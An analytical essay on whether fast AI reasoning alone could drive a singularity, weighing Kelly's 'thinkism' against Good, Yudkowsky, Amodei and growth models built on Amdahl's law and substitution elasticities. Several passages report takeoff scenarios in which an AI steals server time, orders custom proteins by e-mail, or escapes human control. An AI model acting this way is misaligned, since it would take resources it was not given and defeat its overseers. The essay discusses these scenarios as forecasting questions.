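# Whether thinking alone could bring about a technological singularity, or experiments and construction would set the pace

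## What is the dispute, and what would "knowledge alone" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or follow. One of the oldest objections to predictions of a singularity concerns physical work. A new technology needs experiments to find out what is true, and then workshops or factories to make it. It is not obvious that faster thinking would speed up either of these. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the term "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he thought was false.

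### Good's argument and the terms that grew from it

The belief that Kelly attacked comes from a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

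Good infers what would happen from what the machine could design, but this inference depends on two conditions. Each gain in intelligence has to bring a similar gain in the ability to design the next machine, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, and somebody has to build the machines. Good had described the sequence more concretely three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). In that account, people first train a machine much as they would a child, then show it how it is built, and finally have it design a successor that is bigger and much cheaper for its size. He expected medicine to make major advances every month after that, and he guessed that it would all happen by 1978. An editor of the volume added a bracketed note at the end of the chapter, objecting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that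 even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks weak, but the objection is an early version of Kelly's.

"Intelligence explosion" now means a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, compressing years of AI progress into months or less. "Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability or technological power, and a "hard" takeoff is a very fast one.

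The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, traced the word "singularity" to a remark of John von Neumann's about ever-accelerating progress, but himself tied it to superhuman minds. He expected such minds to bring rapid change because they could test ideas by thinking. Animals, he argued, adapt only as fast as natural selection, which tries out each variation in the world itself. People can run what-ifs in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, machines that ran the what-ifs faster still would open a gap between themselves and people as wide as the one between people and other animals. He said he had only analogies to offer for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after such machines arrived.

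The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the word "singularity" by comparison with a black hole. In a passage reproduced in Nova (2004), it said that our model of the future breaks down once the future contains smarter-than-human minds, much as physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole. This is a claim about prediction and includes no timetable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, eventually told readers of his website to "forget the word" because it had picked up so many other meanings.

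Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also insisted that an intelligence explosion and a general speed-up of the economy or of technology are separate theses. His example of a speed-up without an explosion comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains. In Hanson's model, the world economy doubles in months, though no mind in it is smarter than a person. An explosion might also occur without a general speed-up, if AI systems improved one another very quickly inside a data centre while medicine, energy and manufacturing outside continued at roughly their old pace. Kelly's essay is mostly about this second possibility.

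### Kelly's "Thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) sees nothing in the universe or in human minds that would prevent people from making a machine as smart as themselves. He thinks a smarter one is probable, though less certain, and could well emerge by 2045 or long before, and he bet that it would come from Google. Kelly then imagines that people recognise an undoubted smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, the ninety-seventh birthday of the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil. He expects that "not much" would happen the next day.

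Kelly was replying to the Singularity Institute essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which the LessWrong Wiki lists among Yudkowsky's writings. He quotes its scenario in which an AI orders custom proteins by e-mail and has the beginnings of nanotechnology within days. He also quotes a remark he finds revealing, that even humans could probably solve the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it".

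Suppose that three hundred years of human thought would be enough. A mind running a million times faster than a human one, the ratio Vinge used in a thought experiment, would finish in under three hours. But this calculation works only if all three hundred years are spent thinking. If they include waiting for cells to divide or for a crew to finish an instrument, the fast mind has to wait too. This is what Kelly means when he says the scenario rests on "a confusion between intelligence and work".

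He gives three main examples:

- Ageing. Nobody, however intelligent, could work out how cells age or how telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes) fall off by reading all the existing literature and contemplating it. The data are not there yet.
- Particle physics. If physicists were a thousand times smarter than they are but had no collider, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles.
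- Fusion. No AI could think over every past fission experiment and come up with working nuclear fusion in a day.

Kelly also argues that experiments are limited by calendar time, the time a physical process takes regardless of how fast its observer thinks. Most experiments on living organisms take days, months or years. A super AI may form a hypothesis in an instant, but cells will still metabolise at their own rate. He expects a true cure for death to need many generations of experiments on living organisms before human trials even begin.

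Computer simulation is the obvious way round this, and Kelly anticipates it. He says people will run fast simulations of cells, but somebody must still check the model against a real cell, and that check takes as long as the real cell takes. In 2017 he went further, arguing that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body does. Both statements may well be true, but they prove less than he wants, because the omitted details don't always affect the answer. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that ignore nearly everything about the Moon except its mass and motion. Omitted details are likely to matter more for a human body than for a moon, which is presumably why Kelly keeps returning to biology.

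One reader of Kelly's later repost of *Thinkism* objected that once enough of reality is in a model, experimenting on the model *is* thinking. This is a fair point about the word "thinking", which in this dispute has to include any computation an AI can run without interacting with the physical world. Otherwise, Kelly would be right by definition.

The essay offers examples but no measurements. The examples show that some knowledge is missing and that some ways of getting it are slow. They do not show how many experiments an excellent reasoner would need, and the case for a fast takeoff depends heavily on that number. Kelly's conclusion is also stronger than his argument supports. He argues in detail that there will be no instant discoveries "the minute, hour, day or year" a smarter-than-human AI appears, but he opens by telling readers that they need not worry about the Singularity in their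 lifetime. A reader aged thirty in 2008 would be sixty-seven in 2045, with perhaps two decades left to live. Kelly's argument about the first year does not rule out a Singularity in those two decades, especially since he himself hopes that the AI would accelerate discovery significantly.

He ends with a forecast that is less skeptical than the rest. He predicts that the expected wonders (personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades, immortality) will not arrive, but that unanticipated benefits will, and that people will be slow to appreciate them. Eventually, he thinks, they will look back and decide that this was the Singularity after all.

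### Three questions in one

Kelly and his opponents often talk past each other because the dispute runs together three questions that could have different answers.

1. *Discovery.* Can thinking find the needed knowledge without experiments, or with very few?
2. *Building.* Once somebody has the knowledge, is it easy to make the thing?
3. *Self-improvement.* Can AI, which itself runs on machines, get much better without new hardware?

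Ageing and particle physics both involve discovering facts that nobody has yet observed. In particle physics, someone must first build the instrument to observe them, while in ageing the obstacle is largely how slowly the organism ages. Fusion involves both discovery and construction. Researchers must learn how hot plasma behaves and also build a reactor that survives it, so solving every equation on the subject would not by itself produce a power station.

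Getting from the equations to the power station takes implementation, which means all the testing, tooling, building, scaling up and deploying between an idea and its working physical form. How much implementation remains depends on the kind of knowledge one starts with. Understanding why a wing produces lift is knowledge, and so is a full set of aircraft drawings that specifies the alloys, the tolerances and the order of assembly. The drawings come much closer to design knowledge, a specification complete enough that someone with suitable tools could build the thing from it. Sceptics who say that knowledge is not enough are often thinking of something like the theory of lift, while enthusiasts who say that it is are often thinking of drawings better than any human engineer has ever produced.

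The claim that knowledge alone would suffice is best taken to mean that the right knowledge is the only thing missing, given the tools, materials and services that already exist. Even the mail-order scenario that Kelly mocks uses existing computers, laboratories and couriers. The claim is therefore about particular technologies at particular dates, and it might hold for a new drug molecule but fail for a new kind of power plant.

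Self-improvement raises a separate difficulty because the system doing the thinking is also the thing being improved. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence and said that three of them depend on better computer hardware. The fourth was biological improvement of the human mind. He also said the runaway might never start, because hardware performance could level off if people proved unable to automate the design work that further improvement requires. He feared a shortage of design, which is a kind of thinking, and said little about factories.

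In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, and so puts its gains to work quickly "without the need to build new chip factories first". Kelly argued in 2017 that the charge of thinkism applies to intelligence itself. He wrote that people have no evidence that merely thinking about intelligence is enough to create new levels of it, and that inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. He is probably right that AI research needs experiments, but most of them run on computers, so their pace depends far more on computing power than on the metabolism of a cell. A person can therefore accept everything Kelly says about biology and still expect AI to improve very fast. Conversely, an AI that never improved itself might still produce designs that existing workshops could build in a week.

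### Sufficient in the end, or sufficient quickly

Many apparent disagreements also arise because the claim that intelligence is sufficient can mean two things. It may mean that a capable enough mind, starting from today's tools and running whatever experiments it needs, will eventually develop the technology. Or it may mean that the mind will do so quickly, within days, months or a few years. The remark Kelly quotes about hundreds of years of thought is about what happens eventually. His reply, that experimental results are not instant, is about speed, so both can be true.

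Two processes with the same return on each round can grow at very different speeds if the wait between rounds differs. Yudkowsky uses an example of this for another purpose: the first human-made nuclear chain reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron gave rise to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly, had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

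Yudkowsky warns that he is not arguing by analogy, and the uranium example doesn't settle anything about AI. But its arithmetic separates the return from each round of improvement from the time between rounds, which the word "explosion" blurs together. Good's argument is about whether each generation of machines can design a better one, while Kelly's is about how long that takes, since experiments, prototypes and failures all delay the next round. Someone could accept Good's argument entirely and still agree with Kelly about how quickly change would follow.

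The return may not stay constant either. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that every improvement makes AI systems better at finding further improvements, but that the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper sketches three outcomes along a spectrum, which he calls fizzle, combustion and explosion.

The forecasts also lie along a spectrum. The protein scenario takes days. Kurzweil, as Kelly describes him, hopes that cancer, heart disease and death will be defeated within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent statement of the fast view from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. That is about ten times the usual pace, but it is compatible with "not much" happening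 on the first morning. Kelly's essay doesn't argue against a tenfold speed-up. He hopes for a significant one but never gives a number.

Few people hold either extreme. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly in defence of the fast view, concedes that science needs experiments. Kelly has "no doubt" that a super AI can accelerate science, and by 2017 he accepted that some kind of AI singularity was possible, though he thought it highly unlikely. The two sides disagree about how many experiments a very good reasoner would still need, how long each would take, and how far existing laboratories and machines could substitute for new ones.

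## How much faster does research go when only the thinking speeds up?

A ten-year research project might consist of six years of thinking (reading, calculating, designing, arguing about results) and four years of running experiments and building apparatus. If the thinking went a thousand times faster and everything else kept its old pace, the six years would shrink to about two days. The project would still take just over four years, so it would go only about 2.5 times as fast.

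Engineers know this result as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for the parts of a program that must run in order. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *S* times faster and the remainder does not change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/S}$$

This factor never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*), however large *S* becomes. In the example *f* is 0.6, so the ceiling is 2.5. Thinking ten times faster gives a 2.2-fold gain, and thinking a thousand times faster raises that only to just under 2.5. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025) applies the same formula to science. If AI does 40% of the work ninety times faster, research as a whole goes about 1.65 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67.

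The gain is much larger if the physical work shrinks too. If better reasoning makes nine-tenths of the experiments and construction unnecessary, the physical part takes 0.4 years and the whole project takes 0.406 years, a gain of about 25-fold.

| Speed of thinking | 4 years of physical work | 1 year | 0.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 years (no gain) | 7 years (1.4-fold) | 6.4 years (1.6-fold) |
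| 10 times faster | 4.6 years (2.2-fold) | 1.6 years (6-fold) | 1 year (10-fold) |
| 1,000 times faster | 4.006 years (2.5-fold) | 1.006 years (10-fold) | 0.406 years (25-fold) |

Speeding up only the thinking or only the physical work doesn't achieve much. Fast thinking with all the physical work left in place saves more time than cutting the physical work to a tenth while people think at their usual speed. But once thinking is very fast, physical work takes up nearly all the remaining time, and the dispute is about how far that part can shrink. For this project to match Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in a decade, its physical work would have to take about a year, a quarter of the original time. A hundredfold speed-up would require finishing the physical work in about five weeks.

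The six-to-four split is invented, and real projects are harder to divide. A biologist also waits for grants, deliveries, microscope time and permission from an ethics board. Duraisamy, who calls his own analysis simplistic, counts peer review among the bottlenecks. Better planning might remove some of these waits, but others might remain however intelligent the researcher is.

Amdahl's law also describes a single job from start to finish. While waiting for cells to divide, a very fast thinker could work on other projects, if there are laboratories to run them, or spend the equivalent of a century deciding which experiment to run next. How much that extra deliberation would help depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

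### How well thinking replaces physical work

Economists usually handle this with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on thinking *T* and physical input *P*, research output *Y* is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 T^{\rho}+\tfrac12 P^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is below 1, both inputs are essential and the scarcer one caps output. When it is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

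If physical input stays at one unit and σ is 0.5, output is 2/(1/*T* + 1), which approaches twice its starting level as thinking grows without limit. This is Amdahl's law again, for a project that is half thinking and half physical work. If σ is 2, output is (½√*T* + ½)². Ten thousand units of thinking then give (½ × 100 + ½)², or about 2,550 times the starting level.

| Elasticity | Output with 2 units of thinking | 10 units | 10,000 units | Unlimited thinking |
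|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.69 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

Estimating the elasticity from past data is risky, because quite different elasticities give similar outputs when thinking has only doubled. In the column for two units, an elasticity of 0.8 gives 1.39 times the output and an elasticity of 2 gives 1.46 times. Few measurements of research output are precise enough to tell those apart, yet at ten thousand units the outputs differ by a factor of more than two hundred.

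Even a perfect measurement of the elasticity today would not settle the matter, because we only assume that it stays constant. It could fall, since a reasoner that has drawn every possible inference from the existing data gains nothing by thinking longer. It could also rise if people had time to reorganise the work around faster thinking. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) similarly note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that, in ordinary production, capital replaces labour more easily when firms can change which tasks machines do.

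Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. But these estimates are for substitution between capital and labour, and they come from ordinary changes in wages and equipment. None covers a laboratory where thinking is ten thousand times faster and the incubators are unchanged. For AI research, where computing power takes the place of the incubators, published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

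Jones and Tonetti point out that a computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing easily replaced other inputs, the share of income going to its owners should have grown. In the United States that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, which is what an elasticity of substitution below 1 would produce. This is the best evidence that the low estimates of the elasticity hold even for very large changes.

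I am less sure that we can learn much about AI from the history of computing, though, because computers left most of the thinking to people. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but humans must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that did research would make those decisions itself. Computers made one kind of calculation much faster while human judgement stayed scarce. Kelly's objection is about a case where judgement is abundant too and experiments are scarce.

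### Growth models with weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat the economy as a collection of tasks that people or machines can do, and that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1). As machines take over a task, its output becomes plentiful and cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as people in rich countries now do on food. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Explosive growth is still possible in their model if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

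Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". His paper with Tonetti has a simple formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, while everything else stays the same:

$$\text{output gain}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite free software would make the country about 2% richer, and with Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, less than 1%. All the cognitive work a person could do from a computer is perhaps a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in this third would add 18% to GDP at an elasticity of 0.3 (their formula gives 19%). The gain rises to 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and output more than triples at 0.75.

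A later version of the argument appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In its example, replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19%, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor on the blog Conversable Economist. The formula gives this figure at an elasticity of 0.2. The post concludes that AI's effect on total growth will probably be modest for a decade or two, since AI will not create more land or natural resources and organisations change slowly.

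These calculations hold the list of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also run two simulations of an economy in which automation leads to new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation.

- If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private sector, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration.
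- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always have a human worker.

No economy will have infinite income, so the model's assumptions must stop making sense before that date. But the result shows that weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it. In the model, growth explodes once a measure of the feedback between ideas and automation exceeds 1. In the computer-industry version, this measure is about 2, but the explosion still takes about forty years because people must do the remaining tasks until machines can. If machines could never do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 at the preferred elasticity. Growth would then fall back to the rate at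 which people get better at the remaining 5%.

The forecasts are less precise than they look. To estimate the past pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated, a method they call their "heroic measurement". On those figures, machines across the private sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The March 2026 paper also includes a warning that its numbers may change. They had changed by May, when Charles Jones (2026) showed growth reaching 13% in the fast case in slides for a talk.

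Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post the blogger wrote after hearing Jones speak, places that 13% in 2040 and predicts at least 30% instead. It mainly argues that Jones's elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If general-purpose robots can do whatever a typical worker can by about 2030, as the blogger expects, the slow tasks in Jones's model disappear. Other limits, such as energy, would remain, but we could learn little about them from a century of data on how slowly machines replaced people. This reasoning seems right to me even if the robots arrive much later than 2030.

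*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces much of the disagreement to weak links. The camps are already moving somewhat closer together. Charles Jones co-authored *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute with modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

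GDP is a poor proxy for the pace of research, because an economy could discover a great deal while still spending most of its money on housing, care and food. The economist Benjamin Jones models research more directly in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These correspond to *f*, *S* and σ above. They presumably differ between cancer drugs and software, so a single speed-up figure for "science" would hide most of the important differences between fields.

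### Thorstad's objection to the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses bottlenecks to argue against the intelligence explosion itself. He disputes the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they exceed people by perhaps as much as people exceed mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time, but approaches infinity at month 18, about three days after passing a thousand times its starting level.

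Thorstad borrows an example from Aghion and his co-authors: if nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm can go faster and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He gives reasons to expect AI research to have parts that can't be sped up much. Computer scientists have worked on search and neural networks for a long time, so some methods may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and a lot of electricity. People may well speed all of this up, but he finds it implausible that every step could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

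This seems right as an argument against Bostrom's curve. If every round of improvement takes at least a fixed time and multiplies ability by the same factor, growth can be exponential but cannot reach infinity on a particular date. It can still be very fast, though. An AI that doubled its ability every month would be about a thousand times more able after ten months.

Thorstad is less convincing when he says that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. His own example allows a tenfold speed-up, and a process that cannot go any faster but takes only 1% of the total time still allows a hundredfold speed-up. To support the objection, he would have to estimate what share of the time cannot be shortened, and he doesn't.

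He has four other reasons for doubt. He thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that physical limits will slow growth, and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. As evidence that ideas become harder to find, he notes that regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

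In a comment on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that improvement can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, provided that the AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty. The commenter also said that long-run economic growth already looks hyperbolic, so a forecast that continues the pattern isn't extraordinary. These are reasonable answers to the points about ideas and evidence. But more research output helps only if nothing else is in short supply, so these arguments don't answer the point about bottlenecks, which the commenter praised as important and often neglected.

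Another reader asked why the acceleration had to be "sustained", since a few days might be enough to put machines beyond human control. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. I think the reader had the stronger argument, because whether a burst matters depends on how far it goes and what the machines can do afterwards. A bottleneck that slows progress only after a thousandfold gain would not be much comfort.

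### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of the bottleneck argument but still expects very fast progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagines AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, work ten to a hundred times faster than people and run as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

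Amodei asks what such a country would be short of. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks we should ask in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a bit more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that could limit those returns:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, machines and people all take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
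- Missing data. Like Kelly, he uses particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and no amount of intelligence predicts them far ahead.
- Constraints from people. Laws, clinical trials, habits and public reluctance all slow things down.
- The laws of physics, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation needs.

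He expects these factors to limit progress heavily at first and less later, as AI finds ways around all of them except the laws of physics. For example, AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces an animal study, or help build a bigger accelerator.

He estimates that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that most progress in biology has come from a small number of discoveries, many of them tools for measuring or editing living things. These discoveries arrive about once a year, often from small teams, and he thinks they could come ten times as often with many more talented researchers. He is sceptical of anything like a century of progress in one year, because experiments take a minimum amount of time and scientists must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

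Amodei, who is among the most optimistic heads of AI companies, arrives at a speed-up of roughly ten. In the ten-year project above, that requires cutting the physical work by about three-quarters. His argument depends on biology being shorter of talent than of experiments. He supports this with examples such as CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, which he thinks scientists could have developed much earlier. The examples are suggestive, but hindsight makes most discoveries look overdue, and he doesn't measure how often talent was the constraint.

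Amodei has since been more specific about AI research than about biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. He also repeated that sustained economic growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible. The low end of that range is close to Charles Jones's fast simulation for 2040, though Amodei expects the technology to arrive much sooner.

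### Dividing the work among many researchers

So far, "a thousand times faster" has meant one mind that thinks a thousand times as quickly. AI companies can more easily run a thousand copies of a mind at ordinary speed, but copies can't speed up steps that depend on one another. Suppose such steps make up half of the six years of thinking in the ten-year project. A thousand copies can divide the other three years of thinking among themselves, but the dependent steps still take three years. With four years of physical work, the project lasts just over seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast.

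Running experiments in parallel can also shorten the physical part. Suppose the four years consist of forty-eight experiments, each a month long. If none depends on another and there are forty-eight laboratories, they all finish in a month. If each depends on the one before, extra laboratories don't help. If they fall into twelve rounds of four, and the experiments in each round run at the same time, they take a year, and with very fast thinking the whole project goes ten times as fast. So the length of the longest chain of dependent experiments matters more than the total number, as long as someone can pay for enough laboratories.

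In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that the usual growth models get this wrong. He starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A country with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge.

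Most models allow for researchers duplicating some of each other's work, so doubling their number might raise the pace of discovery by only 40%. But every further doubling brings the same proportional gain, so with enough researchers, progress can be arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more changes at once, but somebody has to develop it first.

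He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. In the past researchers were usually scarcer, but automation could reverse that by quickly making them abundant.

The outcome depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard forecast of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

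Trammell identifies two limits on AI research. The first is that training a model involves long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to find a million different useful things to do and learn from one another's results. They have some advantages over people, since they can share code and records without years of training, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

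Trammell doesn't rule out an explosion, since AI researchers could also become individually smarter and developers could train them to think more differently from one another. But he complains that hardly anyone has measured how well research can be divided among many researchers. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would give an estimate of the ceiling, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling rises.

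## Can better reasoning take the place of experiments?

People who expect a fast takeoff usually think better reasoning would make most of the physical work in research unnecessary. They argue that human scientists need so many experiments because they learn too little from each, and that a better reasoner would run fewer, faster experiments and work out the rest by reasoning.

### Learning more from less data

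*Think Twice*, the reply to Kelly, argues that the more intelligent or specialised an agent is, the less information it needs to reach a given conclusion. In one of its examples, half the people in a study recognised a portrait of Napoleon from an image of 6 by 7 pixels, which holds about 168 bits. The essay suggests that a mind with algorithms as well suited to scientific data as ours are to faces might make breakthroughs from far fewer observations than we would expect. There may also be general methods of reasoning, comparable to the scientific method, that nobody has found yet.

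The Napoleon example shows less than it seems to, because the viewers presumably already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of ten thousand familiar ones takes only about 13 bits, so 168 were plenty, but nobody could have learned the shape of his nose from 42 pixels. A viewer who already has a lot of data can infer a lot from a little more, and an AI would have a great deal of data to start with. One reader of *Think Twice* argued that a superintelligence could combine existing results on a scale that people can't, without new experiments. The author liked the point but asked for cases in which such research had led to a breakthrough.

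Yudkowsky made a much more ambitious claim in *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140, one star every second brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256, and people read the changes as binary code. The changes stop after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, and physicists spend years studying what appears to be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect, because by then they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

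The senders are slow and rather dim aliens who are probably running our universe on a computer. The humans study the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and send orders to their protein laboratories. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the aliens. Yudkowsky uses the story to show a superintelligence's position from the inside. He argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

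Yudkowsky says that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This limit still allows far more efficient learning than human science achieves, since twenty ideal yes-or-no observations would single out one hypothesis from about a million. But an observation is ideal only if the surviving hypotheses disagree about it, with half the probability on each answer. Yudkowsky also says that redundant data add nothing, and that an observation reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

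A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the apple claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal thinks the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot, perhaps that objects exist, move in three dimensions and accelerate. The returns would then diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to what it had learned from the first 2,000.

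### Running fewer and faster experiments

Since science does need some experiments, the author of *Think Twice* proposes four ways to get through them sooner:

- Run each one faster. It may be possible to build chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run more quickly than the cell does.
- Use less material. An experimenter could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower. Better sensors might learn from ten cells what now takes a million.
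- Run many at once. One robotic system tests 1,536 compounds together, using 23 nanolitres of each, and the author imagines warehouses full of such machines.
- Choose them better. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find out.

The last figure is only an illustration, but it is achievable in a favourable case. Suppose that one of a thousand chemicals kills a certain kind of cell, and that each test takes a week. A biologist who tests the chemicals one at a time will need about 500 tests on average, or nearly ten years. If she instead mixes half of them together, sees whether the cells die, and keeps halving the group that contains the poison, she needs only ten tests, or ten weeks. Under Yudkowsky's limit, even a perfect reasoner could not reliably find the poison with fewer yes-or-no results, because nine halvings still leave about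 two candidates.

With a thousand dishes, the biologist could test every chemical at once and finish in a week without any clever reasoning. But neither method takes less than a week unless she finds an earlier sign that the cells will die. The halving method works only if exactly one chemical is poisonous and the chemicals don't affect one another. Biological causes often interact, and when they do, she needs more tests.

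*Think Twice* also questions whether Kelly has chosen the right problem. He assumes that ending ageing requires a full account of how cells age, but repairing the damage faster than it builds up might be enough, and could need far fewer experiments. This is a good point about research in general, because skilled scientists often replace a hard question with an easier one that serves the same purpose. It doesn't show that the easier question about ageing can be answered quickly.

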